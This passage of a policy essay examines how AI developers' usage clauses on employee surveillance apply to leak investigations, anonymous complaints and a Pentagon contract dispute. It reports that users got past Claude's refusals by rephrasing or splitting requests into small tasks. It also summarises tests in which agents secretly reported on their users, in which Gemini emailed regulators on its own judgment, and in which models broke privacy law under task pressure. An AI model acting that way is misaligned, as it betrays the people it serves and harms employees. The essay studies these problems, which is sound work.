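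An employer that wants evidence for the police faces further restrictions. OpenAI requires its own approval for law enforcement uses, and Anthropic forbids using its models to suggest decisions to investigate or charge anyone in a criminal justice process. Although a private company isn't a police force, managers in Dubai who ask the agent whether the evidence justifies prosecuting an engineer are close to what Anthropic's rule describes.

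### Hewlett-Packard and the assurance that everything was legal

In 2005 and 2006, the computer maker Hewlett-Packard investigated leaks from its board of directors. Lawyers interviewed the directors but did not find the source. The company then turned to outside investigators, who hired someone to get phone records by pretexting, or posing as another person. The targets included directors and nine journalists.

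The company had told the investigators to obey the law. According to Hewlett-Packard's *Form 8-K* (2006), a filing with the SEC, the investigators and their lawyer confirmed that their techniques were legal. A committee of the board later consulted another law firm, which advised that pretexting was "not generally unlawful" at the time, except against financial institutions, but couldn't confirm that the investigators had complied with the law in every respect.

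A month after the filing, California's attorney general charged the company's former chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, its former ethics chief and three investigators with four felonies each. A judge dismissed the case against Dunn in 2007. The ethics chief and two investigators pleaded no contest to one count and did 96 hours of community service, after which the court was to drop the count. The remaining investigator pleaded guilty to federal charges and was sentenced to three months in prison in 2012. Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle California's civil claims, according to RCFP's *HP to pay $14.5 million settlement in ‘pretexting’ scandal* (2006). Of that, $13.5 million went into a fund for prosecuting privacy crimes and $650,000 was for penalties.

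The SEC separately found that the company had failed to disclose why a director resigned over the affair. In January 2007, Congress made it a federal crime to get phone records by pretexting, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

A customer bound by a ban on "unlawful monitoring" could have shown its AI developer the same legal assurances that Hewlett-Packard received. The developer would have had to decide whether to believe them months before a prosecutor disagreed. Under a ban on monitoring without consent, the developer would only have needed to know that the directors and journalists hadn't agreed. But the consent rule would also have stopped the company from using a model to search the call logs of its own office phones, a practice that would have been much easier to defend.

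The investigation found a source. The company said that director George Keyworth acknowledged the leak at a board meeting in May 2006, though he later denied having disclosed confidential information without authorization. An investigation can therefore identify a source without settling whether that person did anything wrong.

### Searching the logs for one stolen file

The search is easiest to justify when it starts with a document. For example, the agent might look only at who opened, copied or printed the battery report in the two weeks before publication, and find twelve people.

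World Labs' clause most likely permits this in all four countries. That includes Germany, provided the works council has agreed to the logging system, because the company is responding to a real event and using little data. In the Emirates, opening a file isn't a private communication.

Anthropic's clause is harder to apply. It covers "online activities" and old data, so read literally, it forbids checking what twelve named people did on the company network. The employer can reasonably argue that the agent followed a document and didn't "target or track" any person, as long as the agent stops at the list. That argument is slightly weaker against Google's ban on monitoring "people". Microsoft's clause on ongoing surveillance probably doesn't cover a single check of old logs.

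The argument fails at the next step. Suppose the log shows that an engineer copied the report to a private account at 2 a.m., and that a competitor had just offered him a job. Under German law, passing on a trade secret for personal gain can be a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. If the company documents its suspicion, it may well be entitled to search his work mailbox for the days in question. Anthropic's clause bars the company from using Claude for that search without his consent, which he has good reason to refuse if he is guilty.

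Here an outright ban blocks an inquiry that one of the world's stricter privacy regimes would allow. The employer loses little time, since a person can read a few days of one mailbox in an afternoon. A model saves much more time on a search of 400 mailboxes, but that search is also much harder to justify.

OpenAI has reportedly built a tool for finding the source of leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a February 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site. When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly feeds the text into a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. The tool suggests possible sources by finding the files or channels that contain the published information and showing who had access to them. The account comes from one unnamed person,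 and it is unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone.

If the report is accurate, the tool starts from the document, as the narrow search does, but can access everyone's messages. OpenAI's usage policy forbids monitoring private information without authorization, which would give a customer reason to hesitate before building the same tool. But the policy applies to customers, and doesn't obviously apply to OpenAI's own security team.

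### Searching every message for contact with reporters

Suppose the log search finds nothing because somebody photographed the report on a screen. Managers then ask the agent to read a year of messages from all staff and list everyone who has been in touch with a journalist.

The list will include people who leaked nothing. The press office talks to reporters every day, and one employee is married to a reporter. Another employee told a local paper, under her own name, that the company's new factory would ruin a wetland. She gave away no secrets and broke no law, but her managers now know that she talks to the press.

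World Labs' clause would allow this search in most American states. Monitoring law generally permits an employer to read stored messages on its own system, and no general federal statute protects a private-sector employee who criticizes her company's environmental record. The search becomes unlawful if its aim is to find people who complained together about pay or working conditions, so the company would say it was only looking for a leaker. The clause would probably allow the search in India too. Anthropic's clause forbids the search in every country. It also protects the journalists, because each is "a person" whose communications the agent would be monitoring.

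In Germany the search would be unlawful, and a man went to prison for a similar one. In January 2005 the magazine *Capital* published details of a confidential plan by Deutsche Telekom, the country's largest telephone company. The company's chief executive told the security department to find the source, without specifying how. The scandal became public in 2008, and the fullest account is in a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2012).

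A manager in the security department first hired a firm to analyze press articles. By June 2005 he suspected a member of the supervisory board, but the company's executives wanted evidence that would stand up in court. He then had colleagues collect the phone records of two board members and two journalists for several months, falsely telling them that the chief executive had ordered it. The records showed who called whom but not what they said. After finding a call between the suspect and one of the journalists, he continued the monitoring and added three more journalists so he could identify future sources quickly.

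The data eventually covered about 40 people, including trade unionists, according to Deutsche Welle's *Data abuse* (2010). Prosecutors dropped their cases against the former chief executive and the former chairman of the supervisory board for lack of evidence. The manager received three and a half years in prison. His sentence was longer than the usual penalty for spying on phone records alone because it also covered fraud and breach of trust. He had taken company money for himself and approved invoices for the illegal work.

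The BGH treated the investigation's analysis of press articles as legal but its analysis of phone records as a crime. The trial court assumed in the manager's favor that the press analysis accounted for most of the two invoices, which totaled about €693,000. An AI agent could now do that analysis in minutes by comparing what a story reveals with who knew it. Neither World Labs' clause nor Anthropic's would normally forbid this, as long as the agent works from published articles and the leaked document's distribution list.

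The court also reasoned that people targeted in a search for a press source can't know about the search, so they can't have agreed to it. On that reasoning, a ban on monitoring without consent bans nearly all covert leak searches, however an employer words its contracts.

### Unmasking an anonymous complaint

Now suppose that, instead of leaking anything, someone has sent the company's internal hotline an unsigned letter accusing a director of hiding battery fires. The director asks the agent to compare the letter's style with staff emails and name the likely author.

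In Germany the search would very likely be unlawful. A confidential channel is meant to keep people outside it from learning who made a report, and reading everyone's emails to find out would be difficult to justify under the GDPR.

American law is less direct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting, and California requires the largest AI developers to give their safety staff an anonymous channel. Neither rule covers a letter about battery fires. Courts have punished employers for exposing a whistleblower to colleagues, as in *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), where the Fifth Circuit upheld $30,000 in damages for an accountant whose employer had told his coworkers that he had prompted an SEC inquiry. That ruling concerned the disclosure of his name, and wouldn't by itself forbid a company from privately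 trying to identify a whistleblower. World Labs' clause might therefore permit the director's request in the United States, and probably in India. In the Emirates, the answer again depends on whether the emails count as private communications.

Anthropic's tracking clause forbids the comparison because it uses staff emails, but the clause fits poorly if the director supplies only signed technical reports as writing samples. Anthropic's rule against unmasking anonymous people would remain, but it covers only harmful purposes such as intimidation. The director will claim, perhaps sincerely, that he wants to ask the author for more details.

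The Barclays case shows how little a person's stated motive can settle. In June 2016 the British bank received an anonymous letter that partly concerned its chief executive, Jes Staley. Personnel Today reported that the letter was about the hiring of his friend and former colleague, and that Staley considered it an unfair attack. Staley tried to identify the author, and the bank asked the US Postal Service for help.

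In 2018 the FCA and Britain's other main financial regulator fined him £642,430, reduced from £917,800 because he settled early. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000 and had to report to the regulators every year on how it handled whistleblowers, including any attempt to identify an anonymous one. New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million that December.

The British regulators found that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had lacked integrity. A ban that depends on an intention to harm would have been hard to apply to him. A ban on "unlawful monitoring" would also have been hard to apply, because he had broken a rule on senior bankers' conduct, not a monitoring law. The letter's writer also claimed to be a shareholder, and the bank's whistleblowing policy at the time covered only employees. British rules extended protection to "any person"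 three months later.

The FCA concentrated on Staley's conflict of interest. He was a subject of the complaint, so he should have left the inquiry to the compliance department. A usage policy could apply the same test by banning anyone accused in a complaint from using a model to find out who wrote it. None of the seven developers' surveillance clauses depends on who orders the search.

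## Who can tell whether monitoring is lawful or agreed to?

A ban on letting an accused manager hunt for his accuser would be hard to enforce, because the developer would need to know who typed the request and whom the complaint named. The existing surveillance clauses have a similar problem, because whether a search breaks a clause often depends on where the employees work, what the company told them and whether they agreed. The developer rarely has that information.

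### Who has the facts

The employer knows the most, including where its staff work, which notices it sent, what its works council approved and what its lawyers advised. But it has a stake in the answer, and the person using the AI may know much less. For example, a personnel director in Chicago may never have read the company's works agreement in Munich.

The employee knows best whether she agreed to a search, but if it is covert, she doesn't know there is anything to object to. Asking the developer may not help either. Under OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, OpenAI doesn't answer a person's request about data a business customer submitted unless the customer authorizes it in writing. OpenAI can redirect her to the customer, which here is the employer that ordered the search.

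A developer may have the prompts, the model's answers and a record of the account's past activity. How much it keeps depends on the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some business customers zero-retention agreements, under which they generally don't store prompts and answers once the model has responded. If a company downloads Llama 4 and runs it on its own servers, Meta receives no prompts.

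The model has the manager's instruction, any standing instructions from the company and whatever files it can open. It might work out the country from office addresses, or find the staff handbook or a works agreement on the company's internal site. But a copy of an agreement doesn't show that it is still in force, and a signed consent form doesn't show that the employee felt free to refuse. The model can ask the manager, but it would have to rely on the manager's answer.

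Developers often deal with this by making the customer promise that any monitoring is lawful and agreed to. For example, OpenAI requires companies that build apps for its services to guarantee that they have all necessary consents and will give all necessary notices. OpenAI may review an app but isn't obligated to monitor it. Such a promise puts the blame on the customer if it is false, but doesn't help anyone discover that it is false.

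### What a request reveals

The table shows what a developer or model can usually learn from a request and the attached files, and what they have to take on trust.

| Clause | Visible in the request or files | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|
| World Labs: no unlawful monitoring | Whose data the agent searches, what it looks for and sometimes why | Where each person works, what notice they had, whether a works council agreed, whether the employer has documented a suspicion |
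| Meta: no inferring private information without a legal right | What the employer wants to infer | Whether the employer has the right |
| Anthropic and Google: no tracking without consent | Whether the agent is following particular people, and through which data | Whether each person agreed, and how freely |
| Anthropic: no scoring of trustworthiness or social behavior without notification or consent | Whether the agent is scoring individuals | Whether and when the employer told them |
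| Anthropic: no tools for monitoring devices without the owner's authorization | What the tool does | Who owns the devices |
| Anthropic: no dossiers compiled to cause harm | What goes into the file, and any stated purpose | The real purpose |
| OpenAI: no classifying people by social behavior | Nearly everything the rule depends on | Very little, though the rule's wording is open to interpretation |

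The agent needs fewer outside facts to apply a consent clause than to apply a ban on unlawful monitoring, and sometimes the request itself shows whether the people being monitored have agreed. If managers tell the agent to find the union organizers without letting anyone notice, the organizers evidently haven't agreed. The German court in the Deutsche Telekom case reasoned the same way about people targeted in a search for a press source. It is much harder to tell from secrecy whether a search is lawful, because American law often allows an employer to read stored messages secretly and German law sometimes allows it on a concrete suspicion.

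World Labs' clause is easiest to apply when a request states its purpose and place, and the purpose makes the search illegal. An example is a request to list the union supporters at an Ohio warehouse. Even then, the developer has to assume that the workers are employees and not contractors or supervisors.

An employer can also hide its purpose. It might ask which employees are most active in discussions of pay and scheduling, supposedly to prepare a staff survey. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) warns that classifiers, the automated filters that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds, may not flag neutral requests for code or data analysis if their training relied on overtly harmful language. Hiding the purpose helps the employer less under a consent clause, because tracking named people without their agreement breaks the clause whatever the reason, but someone still has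 to notice that the "survey" tracks named people.

### How developers enforce the rules

OpenAI used to require customers to register their applications, which gave it a chance to ask questions. In November 2022 it dropped the requirement and announced that it would look for violations with automated and manual methods. A reviewer using these methods usually sees a search after it has begun, and has to work out the circumstances from the prompts.

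Anthropic's Safeguards Team handles detection and monitoring, and some products also block outputs in real time. Anthropic tells customers that a block doesn't by itself mean they have broken the policy. In some fields, customers can apply for adjusted safeguards by showing who they are and what they do. The policy lists programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none that would let an employer submit a works agreement or its staff's consent forms.

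Human judgment matters because many prompts look the same whether the user is honest or not. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, and says it looks for patterns of behavior instead of judging isolated requests. This approach is suited to detecting a government office that produces surveillance reports every day, but an employer's search for a leaker may show no pattern, because it may consist of one instruction from an account that otherwise writes job advertisements.

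If a developer suspends the employer, the employer could present its evidence in an appeal. OpenAI allows customers to appeal, and a company could send its notices, consent forms and a letter from its lawyers. The developer would then know more, but only what the employer had chosen to show it. The process doesn't require the developer to hear from the employees.

### The cases that developers have published

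Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public record of enforcement against surveillance. Its surveillance section describes ten cases that the company disrupted between January and July.

| Suspected user | What the user did with Claude |
|---|---|
| An Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor | Built a platform that sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and politics |
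| A contractor for Chinese state security | Profiled Uyghurs in Syria and tried to recruit informants |
| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit | Compiled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures |
| Chinese local police and security bodies | Monitored petitioners and dissidents, and named ten private citizens for "control" |
| A contractor for the Chinese government | Wrote regular briefings on dissidents, minorities, and labor and student activists |
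| Two linked Iranian security units | Built software for a surveillance database and a browser extension that harvested identities |
| A consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Designed a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
| An Iran-linked group | Automated the profiling of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora |
| Another Iran-linked user | Designed parts of a system combining license-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers |
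| An Iranian user with 16 free accounts | Developed spyware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran |

None of these users was a private employer watching its own staff. The monitoring of labor activists comes closest to the union case, but the client there was probably a government.

Anthropic bases its action on its own policy, which it summarizes as prohibiting "non-consensual surveillance and profiling" and the violation of civil liberties and human rights. It doesn't argue that the surveillance broke local law. The Chinese police unit's work inside China may well have been lawful there. Under a clause like World Labs', Anthropic would have had to settle whether that work was lawful before it could rely on the clause.

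Illegality can be visible in a request, as in the Mali case. Malian law requires a court order for some surveillance records, and the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the component that wrote dossiers on phone numbers. A reviewer who knew the law could have recognized the attempt to avoid it. Even so, Anthropic presents the case as a violation of its policy. The ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but not the surveillance, because the finished system ran on the client's premises with a local model.

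Anthropic says it "identified" the ten operations but does not say which signal led to each one. Elsewhere in the report, it says a tip from OpenAI led it to a Kenyan influence campaign. Several of the surveillance users also revealed a lot about themselves. One disclosed that he was an information security officer for the Chinese state, and others told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government. A personnel manager who writes "find out who is organizing the union" is just as open, but one who has read the usage policy may be more guarded.

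The safeguards worked unevenly. Claude refused to write one weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got the list of ten people. It refused the Iranian units' explicit profiling requests but helped with many of their requests for surveillance software. In the spyware case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the user split the work into small tasks. In the leak case, an employer could split the work in the same way, asking for the access logs one day, a summary of twelve mailboxes the next and a list of outside contacts the day after.

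OpenAI's October 2025 report describes similar users. OpenAI banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities, including one whose user wanted promotional material for a tool to scan social media for political and religious content. Another user asked for a proposal for a system to warn of travel by people classed as high-risk and "Uyghur-related". OpenAI said the users had breached its policies on national security uses, so it did not rely on local law or its privacy rules.

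One request in that report closely resembles the union case: a user asked ChatGPT to identify the organizers of a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't include the organizers' names. An employer's agent has far more useful information, because the company gives it access to the messages people use to organize.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another case, in which a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign to silence critics. ChatGPT refused to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, but later progress reports suggested the operation went ahead without it. This was mainly an influence campaign, and again no private employer was involved.

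No employer appears in these cases, but that is weak evidence about what employers do. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel threats rather than typical misuse, and OpenAI also describes its Chinese cases as a selection. A threat report would be unlikely to include a company that lost its account for searching staff email.

### How little developers disclose

In 2024 Klyman found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their usage policies. He also noted that neither the EU AI Act nor AI companies' voluntary commitments to the US government required enforcement, whereas Chinese rules require providers to act against illegal uses. But strict enforcement can shut out researchers and block beneficial uses.

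Developers have published much more about individual cases since then. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks it had disrupted. But the cases a developer chooses to publish can't show how many violations it misses or how often it suspends an innocent customer. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* points out that OpenAI gave little detail on whether its content classifiers had worked in Operation Peer Review, an earlier surveillance case. It calls for regular, independent audits with enough access to the models to test them properly.

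A developer may also have a rule and not enforce it. According to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, xAI had said it would suspend users who made sexualized images of women and children with Grok, but by January 2026 it had done little to stop them. A covert search of staff email is harder to detect than those images, which were public and easy to recognize, so an employee has even less reason to assume that a developer will catch it.

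### What developers tell their models to do

A model can apply a rule before anyone at the developer reads the prompt. Developers arrange this by training models to refuse certain requests or by filtering their answers.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told models not to compile dossiers on private individuals and to be especially careful with requests that could enable unauthorized monitoring. It allowed ordinary uses of staff data, such as looking someone up in a company directory. The union case looks more like compiling dossiers than a directory lookup. The leak case is less clear, since a manager could reasonably say that the company had authorized the inquiry.

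Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction from a business that deploys it if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, but should give less leeway as the potential harm grows. Claude should also refuse to help a business act illegally against Claude's own users, for instance through unauthorized data collection. That protection depends on the law, unlike the tracking clause in Anthropic's usage policy.

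An employee's protection also depends on whether she is the user. If a company installs Claude on her laptop with hidden instructions to report on her, she is the user, and the rule on illegal acts against users protects her. If a manager has Claude search her mailbox, the manager is the user and she is a third party. The constitution says Claude should still act like a conscientious professional, who wouldn't harm or deceive third parties for a client, but Claude has to judge whether a leak inquiry is harmful. The constitution also says that Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or see the wider situation.

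### Tests on employee surveillance

No published test appears to have given a model either the union case or the leak case. The closest is SurveilBench, a set of 330 scenarios that *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses to test whether AI agents report on the people they work for.

Each scenario has 11 invented files from a company, school or police force. Five files contain evidence of something reportable, five are routine documents and one is a contact list. The evidence ranges from serious public dangers, such as batteries that burn people in their homes, to private matters such as job hunting, political activity or religion. Twenty-seven of the scenarios contain nothing to report. The agent's task is to summarize the user's documents, and it can send email.

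The researchers first gave ten models general instructions that didn't mention reporting. Six of them reported some users anyway. Four of the six did so in only a small share of scenarios, but GLM 5.1 reported in more than 35 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90 percent. The models mostly reported public dangers, and the reports of private matters came mainly from GLM and the Gemini models.

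The researchers then had another model rewrite the agent's standing instructions to encourage surveillance, which took a few rounds of edits and cost less than $12. With the new instructions, almost all the models reported in more than 75 percent of cases. An employer therefore wouldn't need much money or expertise to turn an office assistant into an informant.

In a separate demonstration, Jeong and colleagues configured Anthropic's Claude Cowork for a fictional doctoral student whose adviser controlled the settings. It had a hidden instruction, which mentioned "career growth opportunities", to forward summaries to the adviser. When the student asked for a to-do list, the agent found a job offer from a startup and told the adviser about it. The friendly wording gave the agent a plausible reason to pass on private information, much as the word "survey" might in the union case.

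Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes did the opposite. When it inferred that the organization was spying on its employees, it treated the monitoring as the misconduct, and in several cases it emailed outside regulators. Some employees would welcome this, but the model could not reliably determine whether the staff had agreed to the monitoring or whether it was legal, so it could just as easily have reported a lawful program.

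SurveilBench varies the institution and the seriousness of the conduct, but not the country or whether employees were notified or consented, so its results show how readily an agent will report on someone, but not whether the agent can tell permitted monitoring from forbidden monitoring. The models tested are also no longer the newest. Jeong and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for its later Fable 5 model shows high refusal rates on a mix of tasks that includes surveillance, though they found that rewritten instructions could bring the behavior back in the models they tested.

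*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests models on 96 requests for help with authoritarian projects, 12 of which concern a surveillance state. A model's refusal to help a dictator monitor a population is weak evidence of how it would respond to a personnel department that wants to monitor employees.

Aithos (2026), a nonprofit foundation, used a tool called LARA to test whether AI models obey the law. It placed 12 models in simulated workplaces where they could complete their task only by breaking a provision of the GDPR or the EU AI Act. In one of the ten scenarios, a manager wants an assistant to infer her team's emotional state from their emails before a performance review. Three AI judges compared each conversation with the text of the law, and experts reviewed the results.

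Across more than 3,000 runs, the most law-abiding model, Claude Opus 4.7, broke the law 46 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 90 percent of the time. When a task required a practice that the AI Act bans outright, the models went ahead in roughly 80 percent of runs, often after raising concerns. Aithos designed the scenarios to make the models choose between the law and the task, so these rates don't show how often models break the law in ordinary use.

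Whether the manager's request was illegal is also debatable, because the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't normally cover the text of emails. The GDPR might still forbid the analysis, depending on facts about the company. The testers had the whole conversation, the text of the law and time to consult experts, but a lawyer could still dispute their answer. A developer enforcing a ban on unlawful monitoring will usually have less information when it reviews a real search.

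## Should a policy follow the law or go beyond it, and can it do both?

A rule that is easy to check can still forbid the wrong things. Even a developer that knew every fact about a search of staff messages would have to decide whether its policy should forbid only what the law forbids.

### The case for following the law

The main argument for following the law is that legislatures have more authority than developers to decide what monitoring is acceptable. A legislature that lets employers read staff email can weigh privacy against other interests, and voters can replace its members if they dislike the result, but nobody elects the people who write a usage policy. In 2025, Gizmodo reported that an American official had complained that Anthropic's policy makes a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies work. An employer could make a similar complaint if a developer forbade a search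 that the employer's parliament allows.

This argument assumes that lawmakers are elected and have considered the question. The United Arab Emirates' federal laws come from its rulers, and most of the people who work there are migrants. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, so its exemption for employers who run their own mail servers is unlikely to have been written with AI agents in mind. Where the law doesn't address a practice, the employer decides, and employees don't elect their managers. A developer's refusal also leaves the employer free to search by other means. This is less true if all the leading developers adopt the same ban, since a handful of companies could then block a lawful practice without anyone voting on it.

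Following the law can also make a policy more predictable. A personnel department usually has a lawyer who knows the local rules on monitoring and can look up how courts have applied them. There are no comparable rulings on what "target or track" means in Anthropic's policy. Some bans that go beyond the law are even vaguer. Microsoft forbids using its services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society", and any dismissal could count as harm to an individual. Adding exceptions doesn't always make a policy clearer. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that the exceptions in its earlier law enforcement rules had sometimes made it hard to tell what the policy permitted.

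But the law is predictable only if you know which law applies and how a court would weigh the facts. A company with staff in four countries has at least four sets of rules to learn, compared with one for a bakery in Ohio, and might find a plain worldwide ban easier to follow.

A third argument is that countries may reasonably differ. In Germany, a works council can negotiate the conditions under which an employer may search mailboxes. Anthropic's consent rule overrides that agreement, even though the staff's own representatives made it and know the workplace far better than a developer in San Francisco does. A country's choice deserves the most respect when the people who live with it had some part in making it. The argument is therefore a good reason to respect German law, but a much weaker reason to defer to the law of the Emirates, where workers have no union to bargain for them.

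Finally, the law leaves room for legitimate investigations. Courts and legislatures have spent decades working out when an employer may search in secret, and a simple consent rule discards that work. Defenders of the rule can answer that it only restricts use of the model, so a person can still read a suspect's mailbox. That answer is fair for now, but it will become weaker as companies build AI into the email and security software that investigators already use, because avoiding the model will then mean avoiding ordinary tools.

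### The case for going beyond the law

Legal protection for workers is often weakest in the places where they have the most to lose. A policy that bans only unlawful monitoring may do nothing for a labor organizer in Dubai, who risks losing both a job and the right to stay in the country.

A developer's refusal won't help the organizer much if the employer is determined, because the employer can download another model or hire an investigator. A less determined employer may give up when it learns what it would cost to have people read a year of messages from 400 employees. The developer may also have a reason to refuse even if refusing changes nothing, just as a locksmith shouldn't open a woman's door for her stalker even if another locksmith would.

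The law also lags behind the technology. When Congress wrote its rules on stored messages, a person had to read the messages, and the cost of that person's time limited how much an employer would search. An AI agent removes that limit without breaking any rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument about government surveillance in a statement that techyes.pages.dev quotes. He wrote that AI can assemble scattered and "individually innocuous" data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. An employer can likewise combine innocuous badge times, calendar entries and lunch receipts to see who has been meeting whom.

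Connecticut and Maine tightened their monitoring rules in 2026, and Connecticut wrote a careful exception for suspected misconduct that no developer's policy matches. The EU, however, postponed its AI Act duties on workplace systems by more than a year. A developer can close a gap in a day by editing a web page, but it can remove a protection just as quickly, without debate or a vote.

The last argument is that lawful monitoring can do serious harm. In most American states, an employer can legally search all its employees' messages for contact with reporters, find that one employee criticized its new factory in a local paper, and fire her.

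One objection to going beyond the law is that companies do many lawful things that hurt people, such as closing factories, and nobody expects their software suppliers to approve each one. A developer therefore needs to explain why it restricts lawful monitoring. One explanation is that the model carries out much of the harmful act itself when it reads messages and picks out a name, whereas a spreadsheet only records a factory's closure. This supports a ban on specific acts, such as covertly tracking a person, better than it supports Microsoft's general ban on harm.

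### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest public argument over this choice concerned Anthropic's terms for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department's terms were looser than Anthropic's commercial policy. By January 2026 they allowed the department to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect certain intelligence. But they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

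The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the negotiations. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

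Anthropic was close to the government's position on most uses. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, it supported all lawful national security uses apart from "two narrow exceptions". It said that its models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

A supplier can defend the first reason more easily, because a developer knows more than its customers about how its models fail. The second is a moral and political judgment, and the government could fairly ask why a company's judgment should override the law. Anthropic also had a technical worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei told the department that existing law "was not written to address" the surveillance that AI makes possible.

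Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply chain risk (a label for suppliers that might endanger government systems) or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

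Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who writes for the America First Policy Institute, gives a calmer version of the government's argument. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses, soldiers can't be sure its product will work when they depend on it.

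The evidence in the California case undercut part of this argument. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivery, so it had no technical means to enforce the restrictions in its contract. Those restrictions gave it a "veto" only if the department intended to keep its word or needed the next version of Claude.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the contract without facing the same problem, since OpenAI also claimed to rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

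According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the company's system "for all lawful purposes". The original terms also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning a list of existing laws and directives. A ban worded this way goes little further than those laws and directives.

OpenAI also relied on other protections: it provides the models only through the cloud, keeps control of the safety software and involves staff with security clearances. These measures could help it notice and stop a forbidden use, but they don't determine what the contract forbids.

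After protests, OpenAI announced an addition on March 2 under which the department shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. This limit covers deliberate tracking, including with data bought from commercial brokers. Covering purchased data matters because American agencies can often buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. The addition reads as a standalone ban except for its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", which EFF, a digital rights group, identified as the problem.

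OpenAI could read the phrase to mean that the contract bans domestic surveillance and that the laws support the ban. The government could read it to mean that the contract bans only the surveillance those laws already forbid. The second sentence of the addition favors OpenAI's reading, since it describes the banned acts without mentioning the law. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for information that an agency picks up about Americans while watching foreigners. The technology writer Mike Masnick had written about this kind of collection in Fortune (2026), pointing to a long-standing executive order that permits it.

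Critics also told Fortune that the government could change its policies, and with them what counts as "lawful". OpenAI answered that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. That would be a rare use of static incorporation, which fixes outside law at the date of drafting. The wording OpenAI published supports this claim better for weapons than for surveillance. It cites the weapons directive by the date of its current version, January 25, 2023, but it cites the main surveillance statute only as an act of 1978, which Congress has amended many times, and gives no dates for the "applicable" intelligence directives.

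Gizmodo criticized the same kind of ambiguity in 2025, noting that OpenAI's earlier ban on "unauthorized" monitoring might still allow legal monitoring. OpenAI's later usage policy largely resolves this ambiguity for ordinary customers by requiring authorization from the people being monitored, but not for a government agency that has negotiated its own contract.

OpenAI later set out a fuller position in its *OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships*. It argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not unaccountable regimes or "a small group of private actors". It still lists uses it won't support, including mass domestic surveillance, which it defines to cover inferring people's sensitive traits to disadvantage them and retaliating against people "for the lawful exercise of rights". OpenAI applies the principles to its existing work with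 the department and to future contracts.

Under its principles, OpenAI leaves hard decisions about force and privacy only to governments that answer to their publics and act within the rule of law. By that logic, a developer could follow the law in Germany but decline to follow it in an autocracy.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The statute in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also noted that,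 the day after the formal designation, a department official had written "we are very close here" about a deal.

Lin didn't hold that the department had to accept Anthropic's restrictions. She wrote that it was free to choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

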